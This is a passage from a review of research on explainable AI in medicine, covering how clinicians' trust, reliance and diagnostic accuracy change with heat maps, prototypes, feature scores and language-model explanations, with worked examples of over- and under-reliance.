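| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Heat maps scored below no explanation on three of the four questions, though Wagner and Schlippe report a statistically significant difference between the two only for speed. The favourite was a box with a written report, which is close to what a radiologist would produce. But a box and a report describe what is on the film, not how the network reached its answer. Wagner and Schlippe also assembled some of the combinations themselves from public X-rays and reports. The ratings therefore measure which format people like, and an unfaithful explanation in that format would presumably have scored just as well.

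For each kind of explanation, participants also judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. About half trusted the incorrect ones, but this figure is an average over all kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show whether explanations made people more or less likely to accept a mistake. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the favourite combination, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

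Some of these mistakes may have been visible in the explanation. In one example from the paper, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, but the report printed under it describes a small pneumothorax and never mentions atelectasis. A doctor who compared the two would know something was wrong, but one who only glanced at the report and saw familiar radiological language might miss the mismatch.

### When the AI disagrees

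*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including four physicians as well as pharmacists, nurse practitioners and social workers. They saw a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus under control, and listed the factors behind the estimate. Participants rated it 4.33 out of 5 for being easy to use and learn, and 3.96 for trust. However, it was a static mock-up with three example patients and preset risk levels, so they could not tell whether it deserved their trust.

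One participant said they would open the explanation only if the AI's estimate differed from their own impression of the patient. Wu and colleagues conclude that participants mostly wanted explanations in such cases, but they quote only this participant on the point.

Reading explanations only when they disagree with the AI is efficient for clinicians and would probably catch some of its errors, but it would miss the errors they share with it. Suppose a doctor and a model each sort the same 100 patients into high and low risk, and each gets ten wrong, including four that both get wrong. They disagree about 12 patients, so the doctor reads those 12 explanations and never sees the explanations for the four shared errors. Shared errors are especially likely when a model has learned from doctors' decisions, as the models trained on first-day hospital charges did.

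Clinicians may also read an explanation without checking it carefully. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, describe a study by Naiseh and colleagues of physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant. Others misunderstood them, or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

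Several of the HIV clinicians also wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. They could already use viral load and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, to recognise a patient at risk. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, he would fix that first. Another imagined a breakdown showing that homelessness accounted for 15 points of the risk, in which case a social worker could look for housing.

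Current methods can't safely support that use. The prototype's explanations came from LIME. Its scores, like the 15 points for lactate in the earlier SHAP example, describe the model, not what would happen to the patient if an input changed. Homelessness may well cause patients to miss doses, but a clinician who wants to know how much housing would help needs a study of housing.

Some clinicians outside HIV care also want practical guidance. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a result within their usual work, while the AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures.

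### Trust before evidence of accuracy

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied how trust developed during a single session. They interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark, while each tried out a model on four invented patients. The model uses questionnaires and basic personal details to predict whether a patient is best suited to treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

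The psychologists saw a plot of the probability of each treatment, made by running the model 100 times with a random 5% of its units switched off. A narrow shape meant that the runs gave similar probabilities, and a wide one meant that the prediction was uncertain. Bars below the plot showed which answers counted for and against the prediction. The psychologists mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they understood the shapes.

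The explanation was clearly useful for one patient. He was afraid of bridges and heights, but his total questionnaire scores were low, and several psychologists found his case hard to assess. The explanation showed that the model had relied on an answer they had overlooked, in which he reported having a phobia. They could check that answer in his record immediately, so they didn't need to trust the model to benefit from the explanation.

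Agreement with the model was a weaker reason for trust. One psychologist trusted the model more after using it because it agreed with them, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". The doubt was justified, because the developers had trained the model to predict the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for earlier patients. A model trained this way will tend to agree with the clinic's psychologists, whether or not their choices are the best ones for patients.

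The psychologists formed these opinions without seeing any data on the model's validity. Its balanced accuracy was 0.79 on patients held back for testing. An explanation may mention a fact about the patient that a psychologist can check, whereas an accuracy figure doesn't tell her which patients the model got wrong. But the bars and plots would look much the same for a less accurate model. If they can make psychologists comfortable with a model before they know how often it is right, they could do the same for a bad model.

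The five would let the model send clear cases to an interview, but not reject anyone or make a diagnosis. All of them considered the lack of patients' own written comments a serious gap, partly because those comments can reveal a risk of suicide. They also expected evidence that the model was valid before the clinic used it.

Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez, in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six health professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and bias in the algorithm both ranked above explainability as factors in trust. Participants still wanted explanations, but as a tool to use in their work. In earlier interviews summarised in *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), clinicians were interested in what data a model had learned from and how recent that data was, which also bears on whether the model will be accurate for today's patients.

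These answers are sensible, but the question was about trust in general. The Danish psychologists also valued validation, yet they came to trust the model during an hour in which they were given none. The reasons people give for trust may therefore be a poor guide to what persuades them when they use a model.

### Doctors, patients and institutions

Patients may want different kinds of explanations than their doctors do. A news report, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

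Counterfactuals may appeal to patients because a statement such as "Your risk would be low if your blood pressure were lower" sounds like advice. But a counterfactual describes how the model's prediction would change, not how the patient's health would change. A faithful counterfactual from the pneumonia model would be that a patient's risk of death would be lower if he had asthma. Both groups also valued causal explanations, which a model that has learned only associations can't provide.

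Other patients don't feel a need to understand the AI. For those interviewed in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, a health professional's endorsement was often enough, though they wanted professionals to make the final decisions. Doctors also seem to rely on others to vouch for the AI. Mingels and Penders found that the Dutch participants largely left trust and accountability to institutions, while the clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with the AI's errors.

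Relying on others in this way is reasonable if somebody has tested the system properly. The danger is that the patient trusts the doctor, the doctor trusts the hospital, and the hospital takes the doctors' satisfaction as a sign that the system works.

### What the reviews count

Individual surveys are small, so reviews that combine them ought to be more informative. Ud Din and colleagues, in their review of 51 imaging studies, classified the effect of explanations in every study that measured it explicitly:

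| What the study measured | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The last row shows that 23 of 34 studies found better decisions, but this may not answer the objection that explanations only make clinicians feel better. The review included studies that compared AI with an explanation to AI without one, and studies that compared it to no AI. The second kind measures the benefit of the AI and its explanation together, and an accurate AI could improve decisions even if its explanation were worthless.

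In one study counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans on their own, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map as well. The final 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant, and because the heat map came last, the gain might have come from reading the scans again.

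The same problem can occur within a single paper. *Explainable artificial intelligence incorporated with domain knowledge diagnosing early gastric neoplasms* describes a system that helps doctors recognise early stomach tumours through an endoscope. Thirty-one endoscopists rated their trust in explainable AI at 4.42 and in ordinary AI at 3.74, which is the right comparison for judging the effect of the explanation. Accuracy rose from 70.61% without AI to 79.63% with the system. The accuracy result shows only that the whole system helped, but a reader who sees both results could easily conclude that the explanation improved accuracy as well as trust.

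The counts also give a study with one clinician the same weight as a study with a hundred. The largest study in the review had 118 participants, but the review describes them as non-experts. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. In three of those eight, adding explanations did not improve clinicians' diagnoses.

Self-reports may be inflated too. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an AI's output better than they did. The 25 positive results for understanding are therefore hard to interpret, because many of the studies behind them asked clinicians to rate how clear an explanation was without testing their understanding.

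Rosenbacke and colleagues reported less favourable results in 2024. Their search ended in March 2023 and was not limited to images, but it found only ten studies that measured trust among practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies, could raise or lower it in two, and had no clear effect in three. Half is lower than the 73% in the newer review, but ten studies are too few to establish a real difference. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

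The studies also differ in what they measured as trust. Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to use them. This is a correlation, and physicians who already like AI may rate it higher on everything. Evans and colleagues asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed. Gaube and colleagues asked 223 physicians how confident they were in their final diagnosis of an X-ray, and annotations made no meaningful difference. A doctor can be confident in her diagnosis because she has ignored the AI, so confidence in a diagnosis may not reflect trust in the system.

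Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether clinicians trusted a system the right amount. An explanation might raise their average trust from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale. Patients would probably benefit if the system was right 98% of the time and clinicians had been ignoring it, but they might be worse off if it was right 70% of the time and clinicians had been checking every result. The twelve cardiologists who read reports on heartbeats could have given the same answers in either case. None of the ten studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate.

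## Experiments with heat maps, similar cases and feature scores

The most informative experiments on whether clinicians trust a system the right amount deliberately mix AI advice known to be correct with advice known to be incorrect. If all the advice were correct, clinicians could not over-rely on it, and an explanation that made them accept everything would look ideal. Some clinicians see the advice alone and others see it with an explanation, or the same clinicians see both at different times. Researchers then compare how often clinicians follow correct and incorrect advice, with and without the explanation.

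### What a rise in accuracy can hide

Suppose clinicians have to decide whether each of 100 patients has a certain disease, and an AI system gives the right answer for 80 of them. An invented experiment produces these results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Wrong outputs overridden (of 20) | 6 | 3 |
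| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 79 |

Because there are only two possible answers, a clinician who overrides a wrong output is always right. The clinicians therefore make 72 + 6 = 78 correct decisions without explanations and 76 + 3 = 79 with them.

Over-reliance rose from 70% (14 of 20) to 85% (17 of 20) with explanations, but a paper that reported only accuracy could still present this as a small success. The clinicians also became worse at telling good advice from bad. They followed correct outputs 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones without explanations (90% against 70%), but only 10 points more often with them (95% against 85%). The explanations made them agree with the system more often whether it was right or wrong, which raises accuracy when the system is usually right.

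If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, and clinicians go on following advice at the same rates, the effect of the explanations is

change in accuracy = 5*p* − 15(1 − *p*) percentage points

This is a gain of one point when the system is right 80% of the time, no change at 75% and a loss of one point at 70%. The same explanation could help in the hospital that tested it but do harm in another where the model is less accurate.

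Clinicians who followed every output would have made 80 correct decisions, more than either group. So a rise in accuracy doesn't show that anyone learned from the explanation, because following the system more often would also have raised accuracy.

### Advice that is biased on purpose

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on acute respiratory failure led by Sarah Jabbour. In it, 457 clinicians from 13 American states evaluated cases on their own and with AI predictions, some of which were systematically biased. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the lost accuracy.

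This is a fairly direct test of Amann and colleagues' argument for explanations. They expected explanations to work best against systematic errors, and these errors were systematic. A heat map could easily fail here. Suppose a model reports pneumonia in almost every patient over 80. Signs of age are spread over the whole film, but the map has to highlight something. If it highlights part of a lung, the clinician will look there and may well find a shadow that could be pneumonia.

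The result doesn't count against every kind of explanation, since a list of feature scores with age at the top might have made the bias obvious, at least to a clinician who asked why age should matter so much. But feature scores and text can mislead too. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse.

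*Do as AI say* reports experiments in which physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to another person. This may be because a suggested diagnosis leads doctors to look for signs that fit it. A heat map could strengthen that effect by showing them where to look.

### Highlighted regions and prototypes

In 2022, researchers led from Johns Hopkins University asked 220 American physicians to read eight chest X-rays each with the help of an AI assistant called ChestAId. The physicians, most of them still in training, were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. They looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice, which was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. As one part of the design, the researchers varied the explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the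 diagnosis, and others saw a prototype, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease that the system had supposedly matched to the patient's.

Radiologists wrote the advice, drew the boxes and chose the prototypes for ChestAId, which was a fictional system. The experiment therefore tests how doctors respond to well-made explanations, without the misplaced highlights that real heat maps often contain.

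| | Box | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The advice had a much larger effect than the explanation. For one normal film, 151 of 164 physicians gave the right answer when ChestAId labeled it normal, but only 17 of 56 did when ChestAId wrongly reported pneumonia in part of the left lung.

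Boxes led to significantly better diagnoses than prototypes when the advice was right. When it was wrong, prototypes did better by 2.5 points, but this difference could easily have been chance, since only about 430 of the 1,735 readings involved wrong advice. If both differences were real, boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses overall whenever the system was right more than a quarter of the time. That is a low threshold, but it doesn't account for how serious each mistake is.

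The researchers also measured what they call simple trust, which combines agreement with speed. It is high when a physician quickly adopts the advice, strongly negative when she quickly rejects it, and near zero when she takes a long time either way. Boxes raised simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification and warn that boxes could increase over-reliance.

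Quick agreement isn't always careless, though. A doctor can check one marked region faster than she can compare two whole films, so some physicians who agreed quickly may still have looked properly. But if the boxes made checking easier, physicians would probably have caught more of the wrong advice, and they did not.

The type of explanation changed how accurate and how fast the physicians were, but they seem not to have noticed. It had no significant effect on how useful they rated the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses, so a survey of the same physicians would probably have suggested that the two formats were equally good. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either format was better than no explanation.

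### Ten people estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues did include that comparison. They asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician in Britain to estimate gestational age, or how far along a pregnancy is, from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, but in this study the participants had to judge by eye, which clinicians are not trained to do.

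Each participant first judged 65 images without the model. At least a day later, they did the task again with a model's estimate beside each image. After another break, they did it with both the estimates and explanations, which matched parts of the new image with parts of the model's training images. For example, a match with part of an image of a 30-week fetus was a reason to estimate 30 weeks.

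| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Participants alone | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimates | 15.7 days |
| With estimates and explanations | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The estimates clearly helped. The further improvement of 1.4 days with explanations was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations last.

The effect also varied widely between participants. Six did better once they had explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. These ten results are compatible with a true average effect anywhere from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit or a modest harm.

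One participant agreed with the model on 49% of images when she saw only its estimates and on 98% once she also saw explanations. Her error fell by 7.1 days. Another participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. They reported that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Since the model was far more accurate than the participants, copying it more often would reduce almost anyone's error, whether or not they understood the explanations. A third participant, whose error hardly changed, said that proof of the model's accuracy was all the explanation they needed, which is close to London's position.

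**Measuring reliance on a number.** An estimate of age is rarely exactly right, so Nicolson and colleagues needed a different way to define appropriate reliance. They measured how far participants moved towards the model with a standard formula:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − model's estimate)

A sonographer who first says 20 weeks, sees a model's estimate of 24 and changes her answer to 23 has a weight of advice of (20 − 23) ÷ (20 − 24) = 0.75. If the fetus is really 25 weeks old, the model was closer than her first answer, so moving towards it was appropriate. If the fetus is 19 weeks old, her first answer was closer, and the same move is over-reliance. Refusing to move towards a better estimate is under-reliance.

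By this definition, participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is not a significant difference. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Even a sonographer who moves only one day towards a much better estimate gets full credit under this definition.

The explanations didn't raise trust in the model either. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.30 to 3.00 on a five-point scale, a difference that could be chance. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates, but their comfort with the idea of using such algorithms at work fell from 4.30 to 3.50 over the whole study. Several found the matched images confusing. One said the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the new image showed the head in a different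 position.

Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones whose estimates had improved. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, though with ten people the study could have detected only a very strong predictor. But AI also affects clinicians differently when it gives no explanations. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* describes research in which AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened that of others.

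### Explanations in the language of the clinic

More familiar explanations might work better for clinicians who find matched images and charts confusing. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) tested this with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about a patient, saw a system's recommendation and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with SHAP scores or with a clinical explanation. Clinicians were most willing to accept it with the clinical explanation, and those more willing to accept it also rated trust, satisfaction and usability higher.

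A hospital needs to know more than whether clinicians accept a system's outputs. In the invented experiment above, clinicians who saw explanations accepted 93 of 100 outputs, and those who did not accepted 86, a difference that would count as an improvement in a study of acceptance. But an explanation may raise acceptance because it helps a surgeon check the recommendation, or because it sounds like a colleague.

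Researchers can separate those possibilities by giving clinicians explanations that make no sense. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a small test of this kind. For ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended insulin dose but shuffled the contributions assigned to the facts about the patient. Experts checked that no shuffled item happened to be plausible, and the doctors didn't know that anything was wrong. If doctors decide just as well and just as confidently with shuffled explanations, they are not using the content of the explanations. Ten cases are too few to show whether this is so, but other studies could easily add the same control.

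Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles and gives explanations specific to dermatology. They wanted to avoid making the viewer guess why a highlighted area mattered, which Ghassemi and colleagues had identified as a weakness of heat maps.

The system's explanations closely matched those of dermatologists. They also significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with conventional AI support. Both versions included AI, so this comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. Chanda and colleagues also measured diagnostic accuracy, but they emphasise the gains over conventional AI in confidence and trust.

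A good match with dermatologists' reasoning is evidence that the system's explanations are plausible, but it also creates a risk, because the system will presumably use the same professional vocabulary to explain a false report of melanoma. Dermatologists may at least read these explanations, whereas Chanda and colleagues note that participants mostly ignored the explanations in the only earlier large experiment of this kind on magnified skin images.

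### Doctors who ignore correct advice

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) found that relying on AI too little did more harm than relying on it too much, although most of the worry about explanations is that clinicians will believe too much. The 125 participants looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and marks on the scan.

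Participants who ignored correct advice lost more accuracy than those who followed wrong advice, and they tended to ignore it when they were uncertain. The marked scans reduced this under-reliance and improved performance, especially for bleeds that were hard to see, probably because a doctor who has missed a small bleed can often recognise it once it is marked. The explanation then prompts a second look at the scan, and it doesn't much matter whether it shows how the network reached its answer.

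*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and that the AI was right in 80% of cases. That accuracy partly explains why under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a doctor who ignores a fifth of the correct ones makes eight errors. She would have to follow eight of the ten wrong ones to make as many errors through over-reliance.

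Yesil reports that, compared with reading unaided, correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A doctor who is right about 80% of scans alone has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1.84 gives 7.36 to 1, or an accuracy of about 88%. This figure leaves out wrong advice and includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it doesn't measure the value of the explanation. Doctors didn't save a significant amount of time, probably because they still had to check the marks.

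*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar pattern from over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and ECGs. They gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Appropriate reliance was well below 50%, but this can't be compared with the 66% to 69% among the sonographers because the two studies define appropriate reliance differently.

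### Aids that do not explain anything

A clinician deciding whether to believe an output could also use information about its reliability, the simplest kind being a score for the model's uncertainty. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw images of blood cells with the model's classification and an uncertainty score. They still agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, which were themselves misleading.

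The experts then saw an explanation of where the uncertainty came from. Four times, an expert became more confident and said this was because the explanation matched their own doubts. Similarly, the Danish psychologist trusted a model more because it agreed with them. The study had no comparison group that worked without scores, so it can't show whether the scores prevented other mistakes.

Another option is to change when people see the advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Some saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it or if it differed from their own. This reduced over-reliance but also led them to disregard correct advice more often. It can be worthwhile where wrong advice is the main danger, but it would be a poor choice for the doctors reading brain scans. Nicolson and colleagues mention research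 on a less drastic measure, an interface that pushes people to examine the explanation before they decide. This can also reduce over-reliance.

The system's record on patients like the present one would be more useful than a general accuracy figure. A screen might show that the model was right about 92% of past scans overall but only 60% of scans from patients who had had brain surgery. Unlike prototypes and similar cases, which show the clinician what the model treats as alike, this record shows how often the model was right about similar patients. It doesn't depend on a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

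An example shows how much this could achieve. Suppose again that a system is right about 80 of 100 patients, but that its mistakes are concentrated. It is right about 72 of 80 ordinary cases and only 8 of 20 unusual ones. A doctor who is right 75% of the time in both groups could follow the system for the ordinary cases and her own judgement for the rest:

72 + (0.75 × 20) = 72 + 15 = 87 correct decisions

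That is better than the system alone (80) or the doctor alone (75). She could not have known to do it from any of the average figures.

The method needs enough past cases with known diagnoses, and somebody has to decide which patients count as similar. If a hospital has ten comparable cases and the model was right about six, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Faults in the data can also carry over into the model's record, so the pneumonia model, for example, would have had an excellent record on patients with asthma.

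### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. A doctor can check a marked area on a brain scan herself, but the sonographers didn't know how to assess a matched patch of fetal skull. The results for respiratory failure show that an explanation isn't enough just because it appears on a familiar kind of image. A doctor who sees a bleed at the marked spot can confirm the diagnosis, but a shadow in the lung can have several causes, so seeing it doesn't confirm pneumonia.

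**Expertise.** Less experienced readers usually respond more to AI advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* covers 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists, the same 223 physicians whose confidence had not changed when annotations were added. Annotated advice helped the internal and emergency physicians but made no significant difference to the radiologists, who were already right about most of the films. However, the analysis covered only cases with correct advice, where any increase in agreement looks like better diagnosis. In *Do as AI say*, physicians with less expertise were also more inclined to agree with whatever advice they got.

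*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes another experiment in which explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians were more resistant to incorrect advice. Explanations may therefore affect junior doctors most, helping them when the system is right and misleading them when it is wrong. But in the chest X-ray experiment, the effect of correct advice also depended on ChestAId's stated confidence. Boxes helped non-radiologists more than prototypes did only when that confidence was high, and helped radiologists more only when it was low. Perhaps high confidence was enough to persuade non-radiologists, while radiologists distrusted low-confidence advice unless it pointed to something specific.

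*Painting the black box white* (2022) links ECG readers' skill to how they perceived explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, less expert professionals found a model's output more helpful, even without an explanation. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to the professionals' satisfaction, trust or understanding.

Experiments differ in how often the system's advice is wrong, and this largely determines whether accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice matters more. An explanation that makes clinicians agree with the system more often, whether or not it is right, will often look beneficial when the system is right 80% of the time, but would look harmful if the predictions were systematically biased. Since researchers choose the share of wrong advice, they should report results for correct and incorrect advice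 separately, so that a hospital can combine them using the accuracy it expects from its own system.

Studies also differ in what they compare explanations with. Novak (2026) describes a reader study of qER, software that marks abnormalities on head scans. Comparing readers who use such software with readers who work unaided can help a hospital decide whether to buy it. But most of any gain may come from the software's predictions rather than its marks, as it did for the 35 neurosurgeons in the review by Ud Din and colleagues.

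Small samples make these results harder to interpret. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022) concludes that users over-relied on explanations of wrong predictions for every chest finding except lung opacity, but bases this on statistical tests that found no significant difference. With only a few experts, a test will often miss a real difference. Experiments with experts are still rare. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), a study of radiologists reading prostate scans, notes that very few studies have examined how well AI assistance works in real clinical decisions.

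## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A language model can explain a diagnosis in prose like that in doctors' reports, and clinicians tend to like these explanations. In a survey by Wagner and Schlippe, clinicians rated written reports above heat maps on all four questions. Researchers have since tested whether clinicians make better decisions with such explanations, and whether the explanations describe what produced the answer.

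### Text compared with heat maps

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 80 chest X-rays to each of 85 doctors and medical students. They mainly sought participants who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. An AI system suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports.

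Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the system's suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the system 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Three radiologists had also rated how factually correct each explanation was. An explanation can describe the film accurately even when the diagnosis is wrong. When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively accurate explanation, participants agreed with it 10.1 percentage points more often than when they had no explanation, and the accurate details seem to have made the error more convincing. In one case, the system wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs of the lung) with explanations that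 the radiologists rated highly, and participants tended to agree.

The combination of text and heat map worked best when right suggestions had accurate explanations and wrong suggestions had inaccurate ones. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. Perhaps they compared the text with the map and noticed contradictions, such as text about the left lung beside a map that highlighted the right. But a hospital can't arrange for explanations to be inaccurate whenever the suggestions are wrong. When right suggestions had inaccurate explanations or wrong suggestions had accurate ones, accuracy with the combination was 3.9 points lower than with no explanation, though this drop could be due to chance.

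Participants liked text alone best and heat maps least, slightly less than no explanation at all. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of text. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases, giving 2,020 assessments. Each case had about 55 words of history and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

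A control group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. The first got a short answer, the second got a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, and the third got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (often called a chain of thought).

| Advice | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
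|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses with correct and with incorrect explanations.)

Step-by-step reasoning beat the short answer by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the list by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3).

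A list of possible diagnoses can mislead by leaving out the correct one. A 59-year-old woman with a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and with tumours in her liver and spine, had a melanoma of the eye. GPT-4 gave this diagnosis in its step-by-step answer, but its list of five offered only metastatic carcinoma, three other diseases of the eye socket and sarcoidosis, so a radiologist who chose from the list would have been wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

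They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors. In their figures, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the short answer. The advantage over the short answer must therefore come mostly from cases where the model was right.

Some of it comes from the model being right more often. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If radiologists follow a correct diagnosis 90% of the time, and would otherwise have missed that one case, it adds

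0.9 ÷ 20 = 4.5 percentage points

which is more than half of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. The step-by-step group still did better after they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But its advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. They point out that this excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. Those are also the cases where the quality of the advice differed, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a better explanation from that of a better answer.

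The groups were so small that a few unusually good radiologists could have changed the result. The short answers were around 63 words long and often included a brief rationale, so no group saw only bare diagnoses. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so radiologists could have improved by copying it. The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as similarly helpful, much as physicians in the ChestAId experiment did not notice which format helped them more.

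The layout of an explanation may affect doctors' speed and trust more than their accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung lesions with a prototype chat assistant. Each doctor judged 40 cases, with explanations laid out as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the assistant was wrong.

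| Format | Accuracy | Seconds per case | Trust (of 5) |
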